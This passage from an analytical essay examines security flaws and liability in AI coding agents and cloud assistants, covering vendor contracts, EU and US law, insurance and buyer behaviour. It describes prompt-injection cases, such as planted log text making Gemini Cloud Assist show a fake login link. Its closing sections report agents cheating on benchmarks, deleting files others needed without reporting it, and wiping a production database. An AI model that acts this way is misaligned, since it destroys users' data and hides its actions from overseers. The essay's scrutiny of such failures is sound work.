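Inexperience doesn't explain the original flaw well. Wiz lists related flaws in VS Code and one of its extensions, with CVE numbers from 2020 and 2021. Claude Code and Cursor had similar problems, with CVE numbers from 2025. By the time Wiz examined Amazon Q, it was well known that a file in a stranger's project shouldn't be able to start a program without the user's consent.

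Wiz thinks AWS probably loaded the servers automatically for convenience. Asking developers once about each new set of servers would have interrupted them very little, so haste or oversight seems a more likely reason than developers' preference for tools that work without setup. Passing all the developer's credentials to every program was also easiest for AWS's programmers, but a program that only looks up documentation doesn't need a key to the company's servers.

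### Assistants inside cloud consoles

An assistant in a cloud console can read text planted by an attacker even if the user opens nothing from a stranger, because it often reads a service's logs. Those logs record requests from the public, so some of their text may come from anyone who visits a website.

The security company Tenable found that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist could follow instructions planted in a log entry. An ordinary question about a recent problem could be enough to make the assistant read the planted text. In Tenable's test, the assistant put a link to a fake login page in its summary, and the planted text was hidden until the user expanded a section of the screen. The attacker didn't need an account with the victim's company.

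The assistant had permission to look up information about a customer's cloud resources, so planted instructions might also have made it collect a list of weaknesses and hide them in a link. Tenable's *The Trifecta* says this "should be possible", but Tenable demonstrated only the fake login link.

Tenable told Google about the flaw on 19 December 2024, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid Tenable a reward, and reported on 5 March 2025, 76 days after Tenable's first report, that it had fixed the problem. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity.

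Google responded by removing clickable links from log summaries. This made the attack Tenable had demonstrated less likely to succeed, but it didn't stop the assistant from reading a stranger's instructions. The fix was reasonable for an assistant that mainly answers questions. It would do much less for an agent that can change settings or restart servers, which could do harm without the user clicking anything.

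Tenable considered this a new kind of attack in the cloud, which supports the inexperience explanation. But it also found that other parts of Gemini already restricted links to prevent data leaks. If Google built those restrictions before Tenable's report, someone at Google understood the danger, but the company hadn't applied the protection to log summaries.

Microsoft had more familiar problems with Azure SRE Agent, which helps customers keep their cloud systems running. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, says the agent did not properly check who was connecting, which could let an outsider obtain information. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), published on 6 August, describes a missing check that could let someone who already had some access gain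 greater permissions. That flaw scored 9.9.

Both flaws look like ordinary engineering mistakes. Programmers have been forgetting to check identities and permissions for decades, and neither description involves a model being misled. The agent still affects how much harm the flaws could do, because a missing check could expose much more in a service that monitors and repairs a company's systems than in a program that displays the weather.

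Microsoft runs this agent on its own servers, so if weak liability were the main reason for poor security review, it should have reviewed this agent more carefully than its agents in editors. Two severe flaws in basic checks within about four months are some evidence that it didn't. To know whether the agent was worse than Microsoft's other products, someone would have to compare it with new Azure services of similar size that have no agent.

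## Who pays when an agent does damage?

After its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Replit promised him a refund. Customers of the other large vendors can seldom expect much more. Standard contracts limit compensation to, at most, the fees the customer recently paid, and US courts usually uphold such limits in contracts between businesses. Two new European laws cover software, but neither entitles a company to compensation for a lost production database.

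### What the contracts promise

Under terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, individual Copilot users must review, test and validate any output before using it. GitHub supplies the output "as-is" and accepts no liability for lost data or profits. Users also indemnify GitHub, which means they promise to cover its costs if an outsider sues. A user whose agent-written code harms someone else might therefore have to pay GitHub's legal bill as well as their own.

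Anysphere, which makes Cursor, owes a customer at most $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater, under its *Terms of Service*. Customers who let Cursor run code without asking accept all the risks, including data loss. Companies that have negotiated their own agreement follow that instead. In June 2025, Cursor made users bear all the risks of its suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Customers also can't join a class action, and they lose the right to bring a federal claim after one year, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

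The same copy of Claude Code can be covered by either of two contracts. People who use it through a Free, Pro or Max plan are covered by the terms for individuals, according to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), they are responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf and agree not to rely on its actions without independently confirming them. In auto mode, the agent usually acts before the user could confirm the action. Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect damages, and caps any damages a court might still award at the greater of six months' fees or $100.

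Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set a higher liability cap for business customers, at 12 months' fees, but exclude indirect losses, including lost data. The exclusion may not cover the cost of restoring a database, which a customer could argue is a direct loss.

AWS (2026) leaves less room for that argument, because it separately excludes the value of customers' content. It also caps liability at 12 months' fees, but counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss. A company that spends $1 million a year on AWS servers and $5,000 on Kiro might recover no more than $5,000 for damage Kiro caused. AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their content, but makes them responsible for backups.

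| Product and customer | Most the vendor would pay | Lost data | User's duties | Outsiders' claims the vendor covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, individual | No figure given | Excluded | Review, test and validate output | None |
| Cursor, standard terms | Six months' fees or $100 | User's risk if code runs automatically | Evaluate suggestions | None |
| Claude Code, individual | Six months' fees or $100 | Excluded | Confirm outputs and actions | None |
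| Claude Code, business | 12 months' fees | Excluded as an indirect loss | Evaluate outputs, with human review where appropriate | Intellectual property |
| Amazon Q and Kiro | 12 months' fees for that service | Value of content excluded | Configure services securely and keep backups | Intellectual property, on paid plans |

An agent that copies a stranger's code could cost its vendor more than one that deletes a customer's database, because vendors accept more liability for copyright claims. If a third party claims that output from a paid version of Amazon Q or Kiro infringes its intellectual property, AWS will defend the customer and pay any judgment, with no cap (AWS, 2026). AWS extended this protection to AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Anthropic's liability cap for business customers doesn't apply to copyright claims either.

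There are some good reasons for the difference. The vendor chooses the model and can filter out copied code for all its customers at once. AWS won't pay if the customer didn't turn on the filters, or if the customer's own material caused the infringement, an exclusion that ConductAtlas quotes. The damage from a deletion depends more on the customer's permissions and backups. But vendors evidently can accept unlimited liability for an AI product when they think it's worth it.

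GitHub's business customers have separate contracts. GitHub's *Customer Terms* refer companies that license Copilot from GitHub to the Generative AI Services Terms, which replaced the old Copilot terms for licenses bought on or after 5 March 2026. Under the old terms, a promise to defend the customer against outsiders' claims also covered Copilot's suggestions, but only if the customer's main agreement contained such a promise. ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* (2026) quotes that clause. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that left customers with all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they used.

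Some companies are rewriting their terms as agents do more. Vercel, a hosting company, revised its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI, including another company's AI, takes actions on a customer's account. The terms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, require people who publish add-ons to indemnify AWS, so a hobbyist who shares a free add-on could have to pay Amazon's legal costs.

Cognition, which owns Windsurf, may also have made its terms stricter. A January 2026 copy of its *Enterprise Terms of Service* told customers to evaluate output before using it. The matching clause in a June copy of its *Master Services Agreement* adds that Cognition "disclaims all liability" if a customer accepts output or fails to review it. The two documents may apply to different customers, though.

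### Previews get fewer checks

Under GitHub's terms for individuals, previews are "not subject to the same security measures and auditing" as the rest of the service, and people use them at their own risk. GitHub first released Copilot's agent mode as a preview in February 2025. The current terms date from 2026, so they don't show what GitHub checked then, but they show that it openly releases some features with less review.

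Other vendors also accept less liability for previews. Anysphere accepts none. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the preview, which is nothing if the preview was free. It also recommends against using previews for sensitive data.

Releasing a preview can be a sensible way to find problems while few people use a feature. But calling an agent a preview doesn't reduce its tool access, so a preview agent with a terminal can delete the same files as a finished one.

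In July 2025, GitHub accepted more responsibility for preview features. *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that the company would indemnify business customers who used them, without the usual cap. The change didn't apply to individuals, and it covered claims by outsiders, not the customer's own losses.

### What could a company recover?

Suppose a company pays $40 a month for each of 20 developers to use a coding agent. The agent deletes the company's production database, and the backup is three months old. The company spends $30,000 to restore records, refunds its customers $50,000, and loses $320,000 in business, for a total of $400,000.

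Even if no exclusion applied, the company would recover only six months' fees ($4,800, or 1.2% of its loss) under Cursor's standard terms, and 12 months' fees ($9,600, or 2.4%) under Anthropic's business terms or AWS's. It would probably get less, because the vendors exclude liability for lost business. If it had let Cursor run code without asking for approval, it might get nothing.

If the vendor's share of harm, λ, were only 2.4%, the review in the earlier example would be worth $24,000 to the vendor, while the delay would cost it $300,000. The vendor would skip the review unless it expected an incident to cost it much more in other ways, such as lost customers.

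Each customer has a separate cap, so Cursor's total liability could be large if one flaw hurt many customers. Cursor was taking in $2.7 billion a year when SpaceX bought it. If all of that came from customers on the standard terms, and every customer recovered the full six months' fees, Cursor would owe about $1.35 billion. The actual amount would almost certainly be far smaller, because many customers couldn't prove a loss that the terms cover, and few would sue individually over a few hundred dollars.

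A liability cap generally can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as the company's own customers. In the PocketOS case, the car rental companies lost bookings but had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic, so any claim against either would have to rely on general law.

### Why US courts rarely fill the gap

US law usually lets businesses decide by contract who bears a financial loss. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, allows sellers to disclaim most implied promises about quality by selling something "as is". Under the code, a limit on damages is presumed unfair for injuries from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. Courts have often applied the code or similar principles to software.

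A customer might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence. The economic loss rule usually prevents this when a defective product has caused only financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies operating oil tankers sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court refused to let them use product liability law to recover repair costs and lost income. It reasoned that businesses can protect themselves against such losses through warranties and the price they pay. The case concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

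The rule also protects companies from claims without a natural limit. If a failed database delays a rental company, its customers, their employers and a hotel might lose money too. If everyone affected could sue, a small mistake could ruin the company that made it.

Product liability claims are easier when a product damages property other than itself. Courts have disagreed about whether electronic data counts as property for this purpose, so a deleted database might not qualify. If an agent's mistake injured someone, the victim would have a much stronger case.

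A vendor can't rely on its liability cap if its conduct is bad enough, though an ordinary missed bug wouldn't qualify. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court ruled that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, and GitHub and Anthropic both use California law for most of their US customers. Many states also refuse to enforce limits for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness.

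Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike could show how far this exception goes. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on even one computer.

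The ruling didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. But if courts accept Delta's argument, a vendor that skips an obvious test before release could lose its liability cap, and λ would rise most for the vendors with the weakest reviews. A company suing over an agent would need evidence of what the vendor had checked, which usually only the vendor has.

Lawsuits about AI agents have mostly concerned harms other than lost data. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The dispute is partly about whether the agent needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a discrimination claim proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. That claim relies on anti-discrimination law, and no equivalent law covers deleted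 databases.

There doesn't appear to be a published ruling on whether the maker of a coding agent must pay for data the agent destroyed. Arbitration clauses may be part of the reason. Anthropic sends disputes with business customers to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them, usually without publishing the decision. A vendor could already have paid a customer for such a loss without other customers or competitors learning of it.

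### Europe's product liability law

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Under the new directive, someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) explicitly includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Software running on the vendor's servers is also covered, but free open-source software supplied noncommercially isn't, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals.

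Only people, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death or injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A company that lost its production database would get nothing under this law, both because it is a company and because the data was used for professional purposes.

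Lawmakers narrowed the rule on data during negotiations. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes. Under that version, a freelance programmer might have been able to claim for a folder used for both work and a hobby. The final wording seems to exclude that folder because the programmer also uses it for work.

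A hobbyist whose agent deletes years of family photos has a better claim. The vendor can't use its terms to avoid liability under the directive, so a $100 cap wouldn't apply. But the hobbyist would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the deletion caused a financial loss. If a free backup existed, there might be no loss to compensate. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not merely copied data, so a stolen password wouldn't by itself support a claim.

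An attack doesn't necessarily excuse the vendor, because a manufacturer can be liable for the full damage even when a hacker exploited a security flaw in its product. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, which could lead to arguments about approval prompts. If an agent deleted the wrong file, for example, the vendor would say that the user approved the deletion, and the user would answer that the prompt named a different file.

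The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market after the 2026 deadline. If a country misses that deadline, people there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. It is less clear how the date applies to an agent that updates itself every week.

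The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's carelessness caused harm. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies with business losses therefore still depend on their contracts and on national liability law.

### Europe's security rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) affects vendors before anyone sues. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, which should include code editors and command-line agents. An assistant that runs only in a cloud console probably falls under other EU security rules instead.

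Under the regulation as adopted, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and tell affected users how they can protect themselves.

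These duties might have changed how AWS handled the attack on Amazon Q's extension in 2025. An incident counts as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, even if the code doesn't work. If the same thing happened now, AWS would have to warn the authorities within a day of learning about it, whether or not a journalist had found out.

But the duty wouldn't have applied to most of the flaws that researchers reported, because nobody was known to have exploited them. It also fits accidental deletions poorly, because an agent that misunderstands its task and deletes a database may not have a security flaw in the usual sense.

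The main design duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable flaws, ship them with secure default settings, and fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also keep records showing how they met these duties. Most can assess their own products, so a vendor could still do a superficial review, but it would have to document that review, and regulators could ask to see it.

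The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with Cursor's reported revenue, that is about $68 million. A fine doesn't compensate customers, but it still raises λ because the vendor pays it as a result of the harm or the poor review. The rules also apply to every vendor selling in Europe, so companies have less reason to fear losing customers while they review their products.

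In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies use a single portal to report incidents under several EU laws. The proposal didn't postpone the September 2026 deadline.

### Draft laws in the United States

Three members of the US House want to make AI developers liable to people outside the contract. On 19 November 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for what became the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of the two strongest AI bills so far. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

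The liability clause would make developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the PocketOS case, it might let the car rental companies claim against Anthropic, which made the model. PocketOS itself might not count as a third party because it chose to use the agent. An attack would be harder to classify because the attacker intends the agent's action, even though neither the vendor nor the user does.

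The clause might also put the cost on the wrong company. Many of the flaws in coding tools came from the editor, not the model. If only the model's developer were liable, the editor's maker would have no new reason to fix them. The model's developer could require toolmakers to cover its losses, which would give them that reason, but a small toolmaker might not have enough money to do so.

Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, is meant to help outsiders sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals had become law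 by early December.

### Insurance

A company that can't recover its loss from the vendor may turn to its insurer. Standard US general liability policies already exclude most claims for lost electronic data. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes policy wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The new exclusions matter more for claims over injuries, damaged property and defamation than for claims over deleted databases.

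Other exclusions could affect software companies more. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability insurance, which covers companies when their work harms a client. A software company whose policy included this exclusion could be uninsured if its coding agent damaged a customer's system.

Cyber insurance is the type of insurance most likely to cover a lost database, but some policies pay only after a security breach or unauthorized access. They may not cover a deletion by an agent using its user's own credentials. Other policies also cover system failures or employees' mistakes, but a company would need to check whether these include mistakes by an AI agent.

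Insurers could also improve security by charging careful companies less. Many cyber insurers began requiring customers to use multi-factor login after ransomware losses rose. In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and companies rarely publish what an agent's mistake cost them. Without that data, insurers may find it easier to exclude AI from coverage than to work out which vendors are safe.

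### Should vendors pay more?

The main argument for holding vendors liable is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor could make a dangerous default safe for $200,000. If 100,000 customers each had to spend $20 worth of time changing it instead, the total would be $2 million, and many would never do it. Railway, for example, protected all its customers within days by delaying deletions made through its API.

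Liability would also give the vendor a reason to be careful without requiring customers to judge a security review they can't see. EU lawmakers describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

Users also control much of what an agent can damage. They decide where to keep passwords, whether to run the agent on a spare machine, and how often to make backups. If backups cost a company $500 a year and prevent $1,000 of losses a year on average, they are worth making, but the company would have less reason to make them if the vendor had to cover every loss.

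Losses also vary between customers. A student and a bank might pay similar prices per user, but the bank could lose thousands of times as much. If the vendor insured both through its subscription price, the student would help pay for the bank's risk. The bank knows its own systems better than the vendor does and can buy insurance that matches them. A liability cap based on fees therefore makes some sense, although six months' fees is a very low limit.

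Courts could take a middle course and hold vendors liable only for damage caused by carelessness. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. In the earlier example, the review would cost the vendor $300,000 and prevent $1 million of harm, so skipping it would be careless. A vendor that did the review wouldn't pay if an incident happened anyway, so customers would still have a reason to keep backups. Courts could also reduce compensation for customers whose own mistakes contributed to the damage.

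This approach depends on judges knowing what a reasonable review looks like, and they have little basis for judging that when a product is less than two years old. Vendors might do the checks that look best in court instead of the ones that find the most flaws. They could also become less willing to admit flaws, because a CVE or a frank security notice could help a customer sue. Disclosure rules, like the EU's reporting duties, would partly prevent that.

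Another objection to strict liability is that it might drive small companies and open-source projects out of the market, leaving customers with fewer choices. A large vendor could absorb a $5 million judgment that would bankrupt a startup. Both EU laws protect volunteers by excluding open-source software supplied outside a business, but they would probably still apply to companies that develop open-source agents commercially. Exempting every small company would leave a serious gap, because a startup that can't pay for the harm it causes also has too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance could fill that gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

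Vendors should clearly pay when customers had no reasonable way to protect themselves. When an approval prompt names the wrong file, or a plugin catalog doesn't check the version it promises to check, even a careful user can't avoid the harm. The case for making the vendor pay is much weaker when a company gives an agent a production key, turns off approvals and keeps no recent backup. The PocketOS incident falls in between, because Railway hadn't made clear how powerful its token was.

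### Would liability improve security review?

The vendors in the table all accept little or no liability for destroyed data, so their contracts can't explain why some respond to security reports better than others. Their other reasons for fixing flaws, such as protecting their reputation, must differ. Weak liability could still make all of them less careful.

For the same products, vendors accept far more liability for copyright claims than for lost data, and several filter out copied code. But GitHub offered such a filter in 2022, a year before Microsoft promised to defend Copilot customers against copyright claims, so liability can't be the only reason for the filter. Microsoft may have been willing to make the promise because it already had a way to reduce the risk.

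The new European laws could provide better evidence. The product liability directive is a weak test for coding agents, because most of what they could destroy is professional data, which the directive doesn't cover. The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties are more promising. If these duties work, vendors should restrict agents more by default from December 2027, and new features should have fewer basic flaws. But vendors usually sell the same version everywhere, so American users may not be an unaffected comparison group. Agents will also have changed a lot by then for other reasons.

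Researchers could learn more from vendors' internal records. They could compare features that a vendor planned before and after the rules took effect, counting how often reviewers delayed a release or reduced an agent's access. The documents that the Cyber Resilience Act requires should contain some of this information, but vendors don't have to publish them.

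## Do buyers punish vendors for security failures?

Under their contracts, vendors pay little when a customer loses a database, but customers can still leave. If enough of them left after every serious flaw, λ, the vendor's share of the harm, would be high without any new law. For that to happen, buyers must hear about flaws and be able to tell which product is safer.

### What share prices show

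Share prices are a quick but indirect measure of how customers react to security failures, because investors try to estimate how much business a vendor will lose. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of flaws in products from 18 companies between 1999 and 2004. For each announcement, they compared how the vendor's shares moved with an estimate of how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. If the shares should have gained 1% but gained only 0.4%, the announcement had apparently cost the company 0.6% of its value.

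The average loss was also about 0.6%, or roughly $860 million per announcement. These figures suggest an average company value of over $140 billion, so very large companies such as Microsoft probably made up much of the sample. Shares fell further when a flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. Small vendors and those in competitive markets also lost more, presumably because their customers could leave more easily.

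A loss of that size would justify a lot of security work. Investors valued Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at $9.9 billion in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025), and 0.6% of that is about $59 million. If a review made a damaging announcement two percentage points less likely, as it did for an incident in the earlier example, it would be worth almost $1.2 million to Anysphere's owners, about four times what the delay would cost.

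But companies can't lose 0.6% of their value for every flaw. At that rate, 100 flaws in a year would cut a company's value by 45%, and large vendors patch more than 100 a year. Telang and Wattal found many of their cases in newspapers, so they were studying flaws that were newsworthy at the time. Flaws may surprise investors less now.

Share prices are also of little use for studying coding agents in particular. Cursor and Anthropic were not publicly traded when researchers disclosed most of their flaws. Microsoft is, but 0.6% of its $3 trillion value is $18 billion, many times what Copilot earns in a year. The effect of losing some Copilot customers would be too small to distinguish from the daily movement of Microsoft's shares.

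A later study, *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025), examined 54 cases in which companies reported a serious cybersecurity incident of their own under US securities rules. Their shares fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days. The results varied so much that, if they followed a bell curve, shares rose in more than a third of cases. Technology companies did about as badly as the rest. The study doesn't cover flaws in products. If a flaw in a coding tool lets attackers into its customers' systems, the customers have an incident to report, but the toolmaker may not.

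CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is a better guide to how customers behave, because only one vendor failed and rival products kept working. The company's shares lost about a third of their value within three weeks but were above their old price within a year. In the quarters after the update, CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. It had offered them extra products and flexible terms to make up for the disruption, so buyers did punish the company, but mostly by bargaining instead of leaving. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is much harder than switching coding agents, so a toolmaker might lose more customers after a comparable failure.

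### Cursor's revenue kept rising

Cursor had several public security problems in 2025 and 2026, and its revenue grew throughout. The figures below are annualized, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Date | Cursor's annualized revenue | Security problems made public |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | $200 million | |
| June 2025 | Over $500 million | |
| August–December 2025 | | Rehberger's report, an outdated browser engine, IDEsaster |
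| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | |
| Early March 2026 | Over $2 billion | |
| April–May 2026 | | The PocketOS deletion, SymJack |
| June 2026 | Over $4 billion | |
| July–October 2026 | | GhostApproval, commands in project settings, built-in browser flaws |

The first figure comes from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which says corporate deals, such as one with Uber, contributed to the jump to $500 million. Cursor itself announced the June 2025 figure, and Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* gives the year-end figure. In March, *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026) cited a Bloomberg source who said revenue had doubled in three months. Oninvest relies on a single Forbes source for the last figure.

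Many reports of the SpaceX deal gave a lower figure, $2.7 billion, which probably dates from the spring. Bao describes the $2.7 billion as about 14 times the figure a year earlier, which would have been about $190 million, roughly what Cursor was earning in April 2025.

If these figures are right, Cursor grew faster after IDEsaster than before. Its revenue doubled about every five and a half months in the second half of 2025 and about every three months in the first half of 2026. Anyone looking only at Cursor's sales could conclude that customers didn't care about security.

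But nobody knows how much Cursor would have earned without the flaws. If they drove away customers worth a tenth of its revenue, Cursor would have reached about $4.4 billion without them instead of $4 billion. Losing $400 million a year would be a severe punishment, and that money would pay for many security reviews, yet Cursor's growth would still look very fast.

The whole market was also growing. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that total spending on AI coding rose seven- to eightfold in a year, about as much as Cursor's revenue did between June 2025 and June 2026. Usage-based billing also lets revenue rise even when the number of customers falls. Bao describes many developers announcing on social media that they had canceled Cursor for Claude Code while Cursor's revenue was still climbing.

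Those developers evidently could leave, but there is little sign that they left because of security. The companies that complained publicly about Cursor objected to its prices. A customer worried by IDEsaster also had no obviously safer alternative, because all the tools Marzouk tested were vulnerable.

GhostApproval could be a better test, since Cursor fixed that flaw before it became public and Augment and Windsurf didn't. If buyers care about that difference, Augment and Windsurf should have lost more customers after July 2026 than their earlier trends would predict. But their makers don't publish the customer numbers needed to check. Cursor's numbers may also become harder to find now that SpaceX owns it.

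### What a company can check before buying

A corporate buyer usually starts with certificates. The most common in the United States is SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on whether a vendor's security controls are suitable and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months. It can show that the vendor promptly removes former employees' access and reviews code changes, but it generally doesn't show what happens when the vendor's agent reads a malicious bug report. The vendor also pays the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers, the arrangement Anderson warned about. GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor all advertise SOC 2 reports, so the certificate doesn't help a buyer choose among them.

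Administrator controls are easier to judge because the buyer can try them. A company can check whether it can turn off automatic approval for everyone, limit which MCP servers employees connect, and keep a record of what agents did. Gaps in those controls are harder to find. For example, GitHub lets business customers list files that Copilot should ignore, but according to its documentation in 2025, agent mode was one of the features that didn't follow the list.

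Some outsiders now test finished products. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes AIRQ, a review of 100 agents already in use at companies. Only 11% withstood a single hostile document, and coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. These results help a buyer decide whether to let an agent read strangers' text at all, but they are less helpful for choosing between coding agents if nearly all of them fail.

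PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and checks whether an attacker could steal data or run ransomware. PromptArmor advertises its attacks as the most successful available against leading models, so they are better for finding a model's weaknesses than for estimating how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. PromptArmor also sells help with assessing AI vendors.

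Buyers can also look up past accidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Buyers can use the list to see what kinds of accident to plan for, but they can't use it or Cyera's count to tell which agent is safest, because both leave out the sessions that went well.

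### Is a long list of CVEs a bad sign?

A product's CVE count depends on how many people look for flaws and on what the vendor does with their reports, so it is an easy but unreliable way to compare vendors. Suppose two agents each have 40 serious flaws. One vendor pays researchers, then fixes and publishes the 30 flaws they find. The other discourages outside testing, and fixes and publishes only five. A buyer who compares CVE counts will choose the second product, even though it has 35 unfixed flaws and the first has 10.

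Buyers of coding tools have several reasons to distrust the CVE count. For GhostApproval, the count makes Augment look better than AWS and Cursor, although Augment was the one that hadn't fixed the flaw. The count also omits the plugin flaw. Vendors have some control over the count too, because many large software companies can assign CVEs to flaws in their own products.

A high count doesn't prove honesty either. A product can have many CVEs because it is popular with researchers, because its programmers keep making the same mistake, or both. Reading the entries helps distinguish these causes. If I were a buyer, I would worry less about forty unrelated flaws that the vendor fixed within weeks than about ten versions of one flaw, especially if outsiders found all ten.

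Buyers who punish vendors for their CVE counts could make security worse. Telang and Wattal's result implies that announcing a flaw costs a vendor money, so vendors have a reason to fix flaws quietly when they can, even if customers then don't know to update. Buyers would encourage better behavior by asking how long fixes took and whether the vendor told its customers.

### Comparing how models behave

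On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a build-file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Cursor's agent took a similar shortcut at PocketOS.

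Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing only that a model is Google's, since the rates for these two Google models differ almost eightfold.

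The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the main reason to care about small offenses. InternetUA cites supporting research that Anthropic did in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Before the tracker, most public safety figures came from the companies that made the models. Gray Swan runs the same tests on everyone's models and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair.

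OpenAI's models did better in Gray Swan's tests, but Anthropic's did better in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Qiezi (茄子, 2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% to 9.1%. Both results can be right because the institute tested older models on different tasks, but a buyer shouldn't expect a ranking to hold after the next release.

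The tracker also tests models rather than coding tools. It has a benchmark for prompt injection, but it doesn't measure whether an editor protects its settings files, what an approval prompt shows, or how quickly a vendor releases a patch. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model identified the right file but the dialog showed the wrong name, a flaw that even a perfect model score would not have revealed.

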